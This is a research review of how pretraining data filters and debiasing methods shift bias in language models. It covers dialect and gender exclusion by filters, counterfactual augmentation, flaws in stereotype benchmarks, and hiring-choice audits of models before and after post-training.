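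The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the dialect software was trained on tweets and often mislabels web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check documents from C4 that the software had given that label. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the software was only 50–60% confident, but in 23% of those where it was at least 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the 42% partly reflects the removal of pages like these. But a separate program that detects the dialect's grammatical features showed that every one of them became rarer after filtering, which supports the direction of the original finding.

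This is displacement. The word list made the corpus less obscene, and in doing so made writing by and about some minorities rarer.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. The same C4 list removed about 4.0% of the mentions of women and 2.2% of the mentions of men. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors most often, although these actors weren't among the women mentioned most.

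A quality classifier that used OpenWebText as its reference had a much larger effect in the other direction, removing about 33% of the mentions of women and 44% of the mentions of men. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. Their share would fall to 21.2% with the word list and rise to 24.7% with the quality classifier. If the baseline is an even split, that rise doesn't count as a reversal, because women's share would still be far below half.

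That quality classifier also shows how a filter can conceal harm. It removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those flagged as harmful by the word lists or toxicity classifiers. Flagged sentences therefore became about a quarter more common in what remained. A developer who took "high quality" to mean "safe" would miss that the filtered corpus was more toxic than the original.

### What newer filters drop

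Developers now often use a language model to judge text quality. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a popular open corpus, had Meta's Llama 3 rate web pages for educational value and then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings on a scale of 0 to 5. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. With this method, developers choose a rating model and instructions instead of a reference text, so any slant that FineWeb-Edu's filter adds could come from Llama.

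Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web documents that the dialect software labelled with high confidence as African American or White mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English documents lower scores on average. These documents were about a third shorter than the others, and quality filters often favour long documents, so length may explain some of the difference. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of documents labelled African American English of any corpus they examined, at 0.0009%, compared with about 0.03% in FineWeb, the larger corpus it came from. The software often mislabels search terms and song lyrics as African American English, so an educational filter would probably lower this figure even if it treated the dialect fairly.

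The most recent evidence concerns filters for harmful text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The word list from C4 accounted for much of the imbalance:

| Who the sentence mentions | Share flagged by the word list |
|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% |
| Women | 61.4% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% |
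| Transgender people | 76.8% |

These are shares of sentences already suspect, so they don't mean the list flags most sentences about women. Results also varied by filter. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people, because it contained no words specific to transgender people.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine warts. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the filters are probably right more often than they were in this sample.

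Nobody seems to have repeated the tests with school newspapers or occupations on filters like FineWeb-Edu's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still relies on the 2022 and 2024 studies for its evidence on whom quality filters exclude.

### Other languages

Most work on quality filtering has been in English, and developers have started to apply its standards to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English filters, including FineWeb-Edu's. They then trained a classifier to predict those scores from the original text and kept the top 10% of documents in each language.

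They checked whether the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter made models worse at local knowledge. On a test of regional knowledge, their largest model got 38.2% right with the filter and 38.0% without any quality classifier. On a test of cultural knowledge, it got 61.6%, about the same as with a filter built from multilingual examples, but only 59.3% with a version of the filter trained only on English text. These results are reassuring about the model's knowledge, but they don't show whose writing the filter removed. A model could learn Brazilian customs from university websites even if the filter removed nearly every blog from the country's poorer regions.

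*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares how a French filter and a multilingual one score a French school essay about poetry. Only the multilingual filter gave the essay a high score, apparently because it had learned to favour headings such as "Introduction" and "Thesis" in any language. This helped a useful essay, but it would also favour people who learned to write in an academic format.

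Taking the best tenth of each language at least prevents English from crowding out the rest. *propella-1* (2026), which compared six European languages, reports that a single threshold for all languages would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Small languages have another problem, since software must first recognise them. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) looked at creole text that filtering had removed from FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus, and found that most of it was in the right language or a closely related one.

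Some filters are openly political. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, blocked websites that spread Russian state propaganda, on the grounds that it pollutes models with falsehoods. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) also describes some remaining Russian text with "strong anti-Western pro-Russian sentiment" as problematic. Text can express that sentiment without saying anything false, so a filter aimed at it would correct a slant as well as errors. That may be a reasonable choice for a model meant to serve countries near Russia, but it would replace one slant with another.

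### What filtering gains

Developers accept these losses because filtering makes models more capable. Sabolčec and colleagues trained small models on the same number of tokens with and without a quality classifier. With the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter, the average score on nine tests rose from 38.5% to 41.4%, and the score on one set of school science questions rose from 38.8% to 49.0%. Earlier work on English found that models trained on filtered text could match models trained on unfiltered text with as little as a tenth of the training. Someone whose dialect became rarer in the corpus may still be better off with a model that answers more science questions correctly.

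The apparent size of the gain depends on the test, though. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a corpus whose filter favours a more conversational style. FineWeb-Edu led to better results on tests of academic knowledge, and DCLM on tests of everyday common sense. The developers ended up mixing the two. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests are unlikely to contain African American English, so a developer who chooses filters by test scores would see no drop in scores from removing it.

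An unfiltered corpus wouldn't be balanced either. Women made up only about a fifth of the well-known people mentioned in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples before the seven filters ran. In RedPajama-v2, which had little filtering, the dialect software labelled just 0.18% of documents as African American English. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because everyday speech in the dialect is rarely written down online. Some writers would also rather keep their work out of training data, so exclusion isn't always a loss to them.

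### Repairing the loss

A developer who measures what a filter has removed can sometimes restore the balance. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that after the company filtered sexual and violent images out of its image generator's training data, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" was 6% less frequent. OpenAI also prompted two versions of an earlier model for pictures of "a ceo". The version trained on unfiltered data produced more pictures of men than of women, and the version trained on filtered data produced pictures of men almost exclusively.

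OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that the filter itself might be biased. The company also set the filters to favour removal in doubtful cases, because it thought teaching a model something later would be easier than removing what it had already learned. The filters took out about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule.

The company repaired the imbalance by reweighting, so that the kinds of image the filter had thinned out most counted for more. To do this without listing every category by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data. If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at p, the weight is

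weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

If the classifier gives an image p = 0.8, images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so the image counts four times. OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories like "pictures of women" without learning to recognise the forbidden images. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

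The repair undid the shift the filter had caused, but it used the unfiltered data as its baseline, so any bias already in the web data came back too. OpenAI said that fixing that bias was a harder problem. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later named the same two likely causes, sexualised images of women in the data and biases in the filter.

Reweighting also can't restore a kind of text that a filter removes completely, and it can misrepresent a group whose surviving texts are unusual. If the word list removed 42% of C4's African American English, counting each remaining document about 1.7 times would restore the total. But Deas and colleagues found that the list changed the mix of grammar as well as the amount of text. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the dialect's most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. Giving the surviving documents extra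 weight would restore the dialect's share of the corpus but not its original mix of grammar. To restore that mix, a developer would have to reassess the deleted documents using something better than a word list.

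## Does changing the data before training reduce stereotypes?

Restoring a group's share of the corpus doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it will be less biased. Checking this requires training one model on the original data and another on the changed data, then testing both. Two studies from 2026 did this on a useful scale. One corrected a small corpus, and the other compared larger models whose developers had mixed and filtered their data differently.

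### Swapping and deleting sentences

Trhlik and colleagues trained small models similar to BERT on 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Words for men were twice as common in the training text as words for women. The researchers averaged each model's scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests of stereotyping, and separately tested its grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

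The experiments needed controls because models that are worse at language also tend to show less bias. Across 16 standard models, the correlation between bias and language performance was 0.75. A change that made the training data worse could therefore lower the stereotype score without correcting any stereotype.

As a control for counterfactual augmentation, the team duplicated randomly chosen sentences, adding as many duplicates as there were swapped copies. It compared the models after equal numbers of training steps, so those with larger corpora got no extra training. Both additions slowed learning, but bias fell clearly with the swapped copies and only slightly with the duplicates. The team repeated the augmented run with four random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its data, and got similar results. The paper plots these results as curves without listing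 the scores, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

Toxic text also seems to contribute to stereotypes. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful, and removing them reduced bias considerably while slightly harming performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the full reduction.

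Having Llama rewrite the toxic sentences instead improved performance slightly but did little to reduce bias. This may be because of Llama's own biases, or because the team had told it to keep each sentence's meaning. It might, for example, have turned a crude insult about women drivers into a polite statement that women drive badly, which would remove the toxicity but keep the stereotype.

The most successful correction used a model to change the gender or race of people in the text at random. In one conversation with a child, "Catherine" became "Cameron" and "she" became "he". This method lowered bias more than adding swapped copies did, and also improved performance. The model changed gender in 79.0% of passages but race in only 5.9%, so the experiment mostly tested gender. It made people non-binary in 27.9% of passages, women in 26.8% and men in 24.2%. That roughly equal split suits someone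 who wants no link between gender and topic, but it is far from the make-up of any real population.

These experiments are good evidence that changing the data can lower measured stereotypes, because the controls rule out the simplest alternative explanations. They are weaker evidence on whether the bias shifted, since an average of two tests can hide a fall in stereotyping of one group and a rise for another. Trhlik and colleagues recommend checking promising corrections on larger models.

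### When stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, which has about a billion weights, stereotype scores rose fastest in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. On CrowS-Pairs, a stereotype test, an early run rose from 46.1 to 55.9 in its first 10,000 steps, and the finished assistant scored 59.7. Overall scores changed little in the later stages of training.

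The researchers also tested whether post-training changes how a model produces a stereotype. In a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", they added noise to the model's internal representation of "Italy", which weakened its preference for "lazy" over "diligent". They then restored the original values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. In the finished assistant, values copied from the base model restored the preference almost as well as the assistant's own values. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, the difference at the main point they compared was at most 0.024.

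Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective corrections have to happen during pretraining. They found that ordinary post-training leaves these stereotypes largely in place, but nobody had designed that post-training to remove them, so post-training that targets them might do better.

Stereotypes probably appear early because they are common patterns in the text. To check this, the researchers measured how strongly a corpus associates two words, u and v:

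association = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

Here P(u, v) is how often the words appear near each other, and P(u) × P(v) is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" four times as often as chance predicts, and "diligent" twice as often. The associations are 2 and 1, so the corpus favours the stereotype by 1. The more the corpus favoured the stereotype in an item, the more the models tended to prefer it, even after the researchers accounted for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000.

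This fits the success of counterfactual augmentation, which changes exactly these associations. But models can also learn a general preference for one gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models whose training data contained more masculine than feminine forms. This overall imbalance influenced the models, but none of them closely followed the gender each term most often had in training. Balancing the counts for "nurse" may therefore leave a broader tendency to assume that people are men.

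### How much of the difference is chance?

Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Each had about a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The 25 data recipes weren't designed to reduce bias, and none eliminated it. Scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4 to 63.7 on StereoSet.

Some changes seemed to help one group and hurt another. Removing Reddit data from the Dolma 1.7 corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Removing FLAN, a collection of worked tasks, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score from 56.2 to 55.3 but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

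Before calling this displacement, we need to know how much scores vary when the data stay the same. Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of a smaller model, Pythia, that differed only in their random seed. Scores for physical appearance ran from 45.8 to 65.3, so the model appeared to lean against stereotypes or to be strongly biased depending on the seed. The category has only 72 items, and the difference between the lowest and highest scores amounts to 14 answers.

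The table compares the standard deviation of the scores, in points, across the ten seeds and across the 25 recipes.

| Test and topic | Ten seeds, same data | 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| StereoSet, overall | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| StereoSet, gender | 1.36 | 1.65 |
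| StereoSet, religion | 2.74 | 2.70 |

On CrowS-Pairs, gender scores varied about twice as much across data recipes as across random seeds, so the choice of data probably affected them. Race scores varied no more across recipes than across seeds, so their opposite movements after removing Reddit may be due to chance. The rise in physical appearance scores after removing FLAN may also be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the seed models were smaller and were trained on a different corpus.

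Quality filters, which keep only the documents that a classifier ranks highest, gave equally mixed results (see table). The DCLM classifier ranks text in a conversational style higher, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier ranks educational pages higher.

| Corpus | Classifier and share kept | CrowS-Pairs before → after | StereoSet before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | DCLM, top 10% | 56.05 → 59.75 | 61.68 → 63.68 |
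| DCLM-Baseline | DCLM, top 10% | 59.15 → 57.30 | 61.92 → 62.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu, top 10% | 59.15 → 55.40 | 61.92 → 60.30 |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu, top 3% | 59.15 → 52.00 | 61.92 → 59.97 |

The DCLM classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on the other. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter's effect depends on the corpus, but chance could explain much of the difference. If changing only the random seed gives scores a standard deviation of 1.21, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 1.21 × √2, or about 1.7, so a change of 1.85 is unremarkable. A change of 3.70 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but 25 recipes allow many comparisons, so a change that large is more likely to appear in at least one of them.

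The evidence is stronger for the strictest FineWeb-Edu filter. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, about four times the standard deviation of a chance difference, and the 95% intervals before and after don't overlap. The weaker version of the filter also lowered the score. On StereoSet, the strictest filter lowered the score by only 1.95 points, and the intervals overlap. A model trained on the FineWeb-Edu corpus itself scored 57.19 on CrowS-Pairs, so educational filtering doesn't reliably produce a low score. Neither test measures a possible drawback of this filtering, the near absence of African American English from FineWeb-Edu.

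### A good average can hide worse scores

Work on finished models gives clearer evidence of displacement. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 2's CrowS-Pairs score with counterfactual augmentation fell from 60.3 to 58.3 for gender but rose from 67.6 to 71.4 for race. On StereoSet, the gender score fell from 70.6 to 64.0 and the race score rose from 63.0 to 67.2. The pattern was not consistent across models. In BERT, both gender and race scores fell slightly on both tests, and in GPT-2 the race score rose by one point on CrowS-Pairs but fell by more than four on StereoSet.

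Lan and colleagues also developed a correction that trains a model to make the same predictions after prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They applied it only to gender and race but tested for bias in every category in CrowS-Pairs. The results for CamemBERT, a French model, show why an overall score can mislead.

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (targeted) | 57.01 | 52.34 |
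| Race (targeted) | 53.04 | 41.74 |
| Nationality | 62.45 | 37.94 |
| Disability | 62.12 | 77.27 |
| Overall | 57.36 | 50.69 |

The overall score is now almost exactly 50 because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Lan and colleagues present this as a success. But race was one of the two topics they set out to correct, and its score went from 3 points above 50 to 8 points below. The nationality score ended up as far below 50 as it had been above. The disability score moved 15 points further from 50, although that category has only about 65 items in the English version, so ten changed answers would produce a shift of that size.

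Some side effects were helpful. In BERT, the religion score fell from 71.4 to 43.8, which is past 50 but much closer to it. Correcting for one kind of stereotype can reduce or worsen others.

### Associations that survive the correction

A model can also score close to 50 on every topic while keeping associations that the test doesn't measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, demonstrated how this happens with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" gives a gender direction, and the usual measure of a word's bias is its position along that direction:

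bias of word w = w · (he − she)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. One popular correction sets this value to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother".

Suppose each word has three numbers, the first giving its position along the gender direction, where negative numbers are closer to "she". "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), "caregiver" is (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1) and "captain" is (0.6, 0.1, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero removes the link to "she" and makes all three words neutral by the usual measure. But the words stay in their old groups, because "nurse" and "caregiver" are still almost identical in their other two numbers and "captain" is still far from both.

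Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased towards each gender before the correction and used an algorithm to sort their corrected embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words and used it to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The classifier was right even more often, 96.5% of the time, on words from another method, which kept gender information separate while learning the embeddings.

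Some of this clustering may reflect ordinary meaning rather than prejudice. "Nurse" and "caregiver" belong together because both jobs involve care, and a correction that separated them would damage the model. Gonen and Goldberg are concerned about how another program could use the clusters. A program that screens job applications might learn from past decisions to prefer words typical of men's CVs, even if it never saw a name or a pronoun.

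Counterfactual augmentation has a similar limitation. In each swapped copy "she" becomes "he", but the neutral words stay the same. If "nurse" often appears near "caregiver" in the original sentences, it does so in the copies too. Augmentation should therefore weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" much more than the link between "nurse" and other stereotypically female jobs. Trhlik and colleagues argue that changing the data before training reaches the causes of bias, whereas later fixes often mask it. That is plausible, but their main tests used stereotype scores, which don't measure whether the links between stereotypically female jobs survived.

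Later work has found the same problem in newer systems. In their review, Trhlik and colleagues report that more flexible classifiers often recover bias that a simpler correction seemed to have removed. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues that language models without explicit bias can still form biased associations.

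### What the stereotype tests get wrong

Both tests contain many poor items. When Nangia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check samples of each, the workers confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items as valid but only 62% of those from StereoSet. This wasn't an independent comparison, because Nangia and colleagues had created CrowS-Pairs. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues catalogued problems in both tests, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) also describes considerable noise in them. One StereoSet item compares "The chess player was asian" with "The chess player was Hispanic". The sentences differ in capitalisation as well as ethnic group, so a preference for one may have nothing to do with ethnicity.

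A score of 50 is also an imperfect measure of neutrality. Before any training, Olmo 2 scored 20.7 on the religion items in CrowS-Pairs and 26.9 on those about sexual orientation. Its weights were still random, so it can't have learned to resist stereotypes. The likely cause is word length, because Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes, which in English is roughly the number of characters.

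Suppose an untrained model gives every token a log-probability of −11, and a sentence has ten tokens whether it mentions "Jewish" or "Christian" people. Both versions total −110, and the test divides that total by the sentence's length in bytes. The "Jewish" version is 50 bytes long and scores −2.20, while the "Christian" version is 53 bytes long and scores −2.08. The test therefore counts the "Christian" version as more likely only because the word is longer. If most stereotyped sentences are about Jews or Muslims and the alternatives are about Christians, an untrained model will appear strongly biased against religious stereotypes.

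The finished Olmo 2 assistant scored 44.1 on religion, a slight lean against stereotypes when measured from 50. It started at 20.7, so training moved it a long way towards stereotypes. A developer who tried to correct the score by raising it to 50 could make the model more prejudiced.

Tests that ask a model questions avoid this problem but have others. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about people in a short scene, such as whether a janitor or a scientist failed classes at school. The possible answers are the stereotype, its opposite and "can't be determined", and each appears about equally often as option A, B or C. A model that always picked A would therefore choose the stereotype about as often as its opposite and get a bias score near zero. Yahia and colleagues found that the smaller Olmo 2 models strongly favoured particular letters, even after post-training, and warn that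 this may explain the models' near-zero scores.

### Do lower scores mean fairer behaviour?

Stereotype scores matter because they might predict what a model does, for example when it ranks job applicants, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), early studies of word embeddings found that corrections transferred weakly or inconsistently to practical tasks. Some later studies of language models also found weak links between scores and behaviour, while others found stronger links when models followed prompts or summarised text. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model's score can change while its behaviour in use stays the same.

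The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) cites research that compared sentence probabilities from StereoSet with a classifier's ratings of the model's writing. A low correlation could mean that bias doesn't carry over into use, or that the two measures pick up different kinds of bias. *Bias after Prompting* therefore uses the same measure, the model's choice of pronoun for each occupation, before and after adapting a model to a task. Better tests of association may also help, such as the one in *RPAM* (2026), which is intended to predict a model's outputs well.

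The way a model writes about people can also change greatly while its stereotype scores stay stable. Yahia and colleagues found stable scores through post-training, but *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that models' profiles of women became less positive. When the prompt specified the person's gender, the sentiment of these profiles was 0.89 to 1.23 standard deviations lower after the various stages of post-training. These figures cover only the profiles of women, so they don't establish that women fared worse than men.

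Researchers could run a more convincing test of corrected data without much computing time. Trhlik and colleagues' method takes 30 hours a run, so training ten models on the original corpus and ten on a corrected one would take about 600 hours, not much more than training BERT once. If random seeds affect these models about as much as they affected Pythia, twenty models would be enough to detect a change of roughly one point in the overall CrowS-Pairs score. Researchers could also score every group separately and check whether clusters like those Gonen and Goldberg found remain after the correction. But models this small can't follow instructions well enough to show whether a correction makes hiring recommendations fairer, so someone would still have to repeat the most promising corrections on a much larger model.

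## Can curated examples reverse a bias or move it to another group?

Developers choose the examples of good behaviour used in post-training, and those choices could reverse a bias or move it to another group. Post-trained models follow instructions well enough for researchers to test them on hiring decisions.

To check whether a bias has reversed or moved to another group, a researcher can show a model two CVs, change only one applicant's group, and see how often the model's choice changes. Many developers publish versions of a model from before and after post-training, so the researcher can run the same test on both.

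### Hiring choices before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated 100 candidates for each occupation from public labour data and made eight versions of each CV, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. The CVs stated these traits outright. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, and the researchers estimated how much each trait and each qualification changed the odds of selection.

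The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, which means the woman would win about 53 of 100 such choices. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. All 20 models favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others favoured candidates without a disability.

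The study directly compared ten pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large because the starting values were tiny. The table converts the study's estimates into two more concrete measures.

| Group | Wins in 100 choices against an equally qualified rival, before → after | Equivalent in years of education, before → after |
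|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6 → 53.2 | +1.2 → +1.3 |
| Black candidates | 50.5 → 52.4 | +0.9 → +1.0 |
| Disabled candidates | 49.1 → 47.8 | −1.6 → −0.9 |

By the second measure, the disability penalty shrank. The base models chose almost at random and hardly responded to anything in a CV, including qualifications. Post-training raised the weight on each qualification by between 235% and 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the weight on qualifications, and the disability penalty grew more slowly. So part of the apparent growth in bias comes from the models starting to respond to CVs at all. The first measure still matters to a disabled applicant, because it shows the chance of getting the job.

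The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so post-training didn't reverse their bias. Their bias looks reversed only in comparison with that of human employers. Wang and colleagues took their main figures for human employers from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications.

| Group | Human employers' positive responses | Post-trained models' choices, averaged by model |
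|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models were closer to equal treatment than human employers on race and disability, but further from it on gender. The comparison is rough, because an employer can respond to many applicants while the models had to pick one of two. The human figures also vary a lot. For example, a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies found that Black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive responses.

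### Loans, admissions and the wording of adverts

The same bias appears outside hiring. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that models don't mention when they explain a decision. They had a language model suggest features that might matter, then edit real or synthetic applications to add or remove each one. They counted a feature as a hidden bias if adding it changed many more rejections to acceptances than acceptances to rejections, and the explanations rarely cited it.

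Across hiring, loans and university admissions, six models showed 43 hidden biases: 22 on gender, all in favour of women, and 21 on race, ethnicity or religion, all in favour of minorities. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and usually justified the difference by describing the same finances differently.

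The totals of 22 and 21 are higher than the number of separate findings, because the team counted different wordings of one bias separately. Claude Sonnet 4 alone accounted for four of the gender biases in hiring. Of the 18 combinations of six models and three tasks, 12 showed a hidden gender bias and ten a hidden racial or religious one. The totals also leave out any preference that a model openly cited, so they don't show the overall balance. Arcuschin and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they tested no base models on these tasks.

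Which gender a model favours can also depend on the wording of the job advert. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to score from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 on average and men 6.85. With words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. Only the change for women was statistically significant. Two audits that used different styles of advert could therefore report opposite gender biases.

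When job adverts stressed equal opportunity, the models gave White candidates an average score of 7.16 and Black, Hispanic and Asian American candidates averages between 8.26 and 8.45. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this "prosocial overcorrection". But the models were scoring how well the job suited each candidate, and some of these adverts said that people from underrepresented backgrounds were welcome, so the models may have been following the adverts. When the adverts asked for "seamless cultural fit" instead, scores fell for every group. Black candidates' average fell the most, by 2.20 points to 6.25, but White candidates still had the lowest average, at 6.16. Without base models for comparison, these results can't show whether post-training was responsible.

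### Applicants over 40

Few of these tests included age. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview for jobs in 76 mostly graduate occupations. Names signalled race and gender, and graduation year signalled age. The table shows the change in an applicant's chance of an interview, in percentage points.

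| Model | Black rather than White, before → after | Over 40 rather than under 40, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −7.1 → −0.2 | about −1 → −2 |
| Granite 4 | −6.5 → +1.0 | 0.0 → −10.0 |
| Olmo 3 | +2.0 → −0.1 | −5.1 → −9.3 |
| All ten models | −0.3 → +1.2 | −2.1 → −5.7 |

In Gemma 3 and Granite 4, post-training removed nearly all of a substantial penalty for Black applicants without creating a large preference in the other direction, as a successful correction would. Across the other models, the average change on race was close to zero. The penalty for older applicants, however, grew in eight of the ten models.

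Granite 4 lost a racial penalty and gained an age penalty, which looks like displacement, but nobody knows whether one change caused the other. The test used short profiles that listed one job title and a graduation year, so someone who graduated in 1991 and had the same title as a recent graduate might seem to have had a slower career. A model that responds more to career history could then penalise older applicants more without any new prejudice about age. Testing with longer CVs that account for the extra years would help to show whether the model was responding to age itself or to career history.

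The post-trained models also agreed with one another much more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models had become more consistent about qualifications. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if most employers use models with the same bias.

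### Are the examples responsible?

Post-training clearly changes hiring choices, but it's harder to show that the content of the examples causes the change. Olmo 3 is the only model family in Wang and colleagues' study with fully public training data, so they searched its 110,295 worked examples about safety. Disability came up almost as often as race or gender, in 4.6% of the examples compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, with 40% fewer about disability than about race and 34% fewer than about gender.

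They suggest that this imbalance helps explain why disabled candidates didn't gain as women and Black candidates did. That's plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The safety examples make up only about 5% of Olmo 3's worked examples, and nobody retrained the model with a different mix. The amount of text about equality also doesn't predict the size of the benefit very well. There was about 10% more of this text for race than for gender, yet women gained more than Black candidates across the 20 models.

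Bone and colleagues tested Olmo, whose developer, AI2, published copies of the model from each step of post-training. Almost all the change in bias came in the first step, when the model learned from worked examples. The age penalty rose from 5.1 points to 10.1, but the model's slight preference for Black applicants disappeared, although the examples included a good deal of text in favour of racial equality. Perhaps such text has more effect when a CV states the applicant's race than when the model has to infer it from a name.

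Comparing a base model with its post-trained version doesn't isolate the effect of the new examples, because post-training also changes the training objective, introduces a question-and-answer format, and makes the model far more responsive to qualifications. A better test would post-train the same Olmo 3 base model twice, with the same recipe and number of examples, and change only how many examples support disabled people's equal standing. If the disability penalty were smaller in the version with more of those examples, their content would be the likely cause.

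### Correcting for one group at a time

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They took three models that had already been through ordinary post-training and trained them further on gender questions from BBQ, the multiple-choice test about people in short scenes. In one question, parents choose between a male and a female teacher for their son's preschool, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. If the scene gives no further information, the right answer is "Not answerable". If the woman has bad reviews and the man has more experience, the right answer is the man.

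Afterwards the models' overall results improved on every topic tested, including those the training hadn't targeted. Llama 3.1's accuracy on gender questions kept out of training rose from 78.5% to 93.7%. But the overall results hid a drop in performance on questions about physical appearance where the scene gave too little information.

| Model | Appearance, too little information | Appearance, enough information |
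|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

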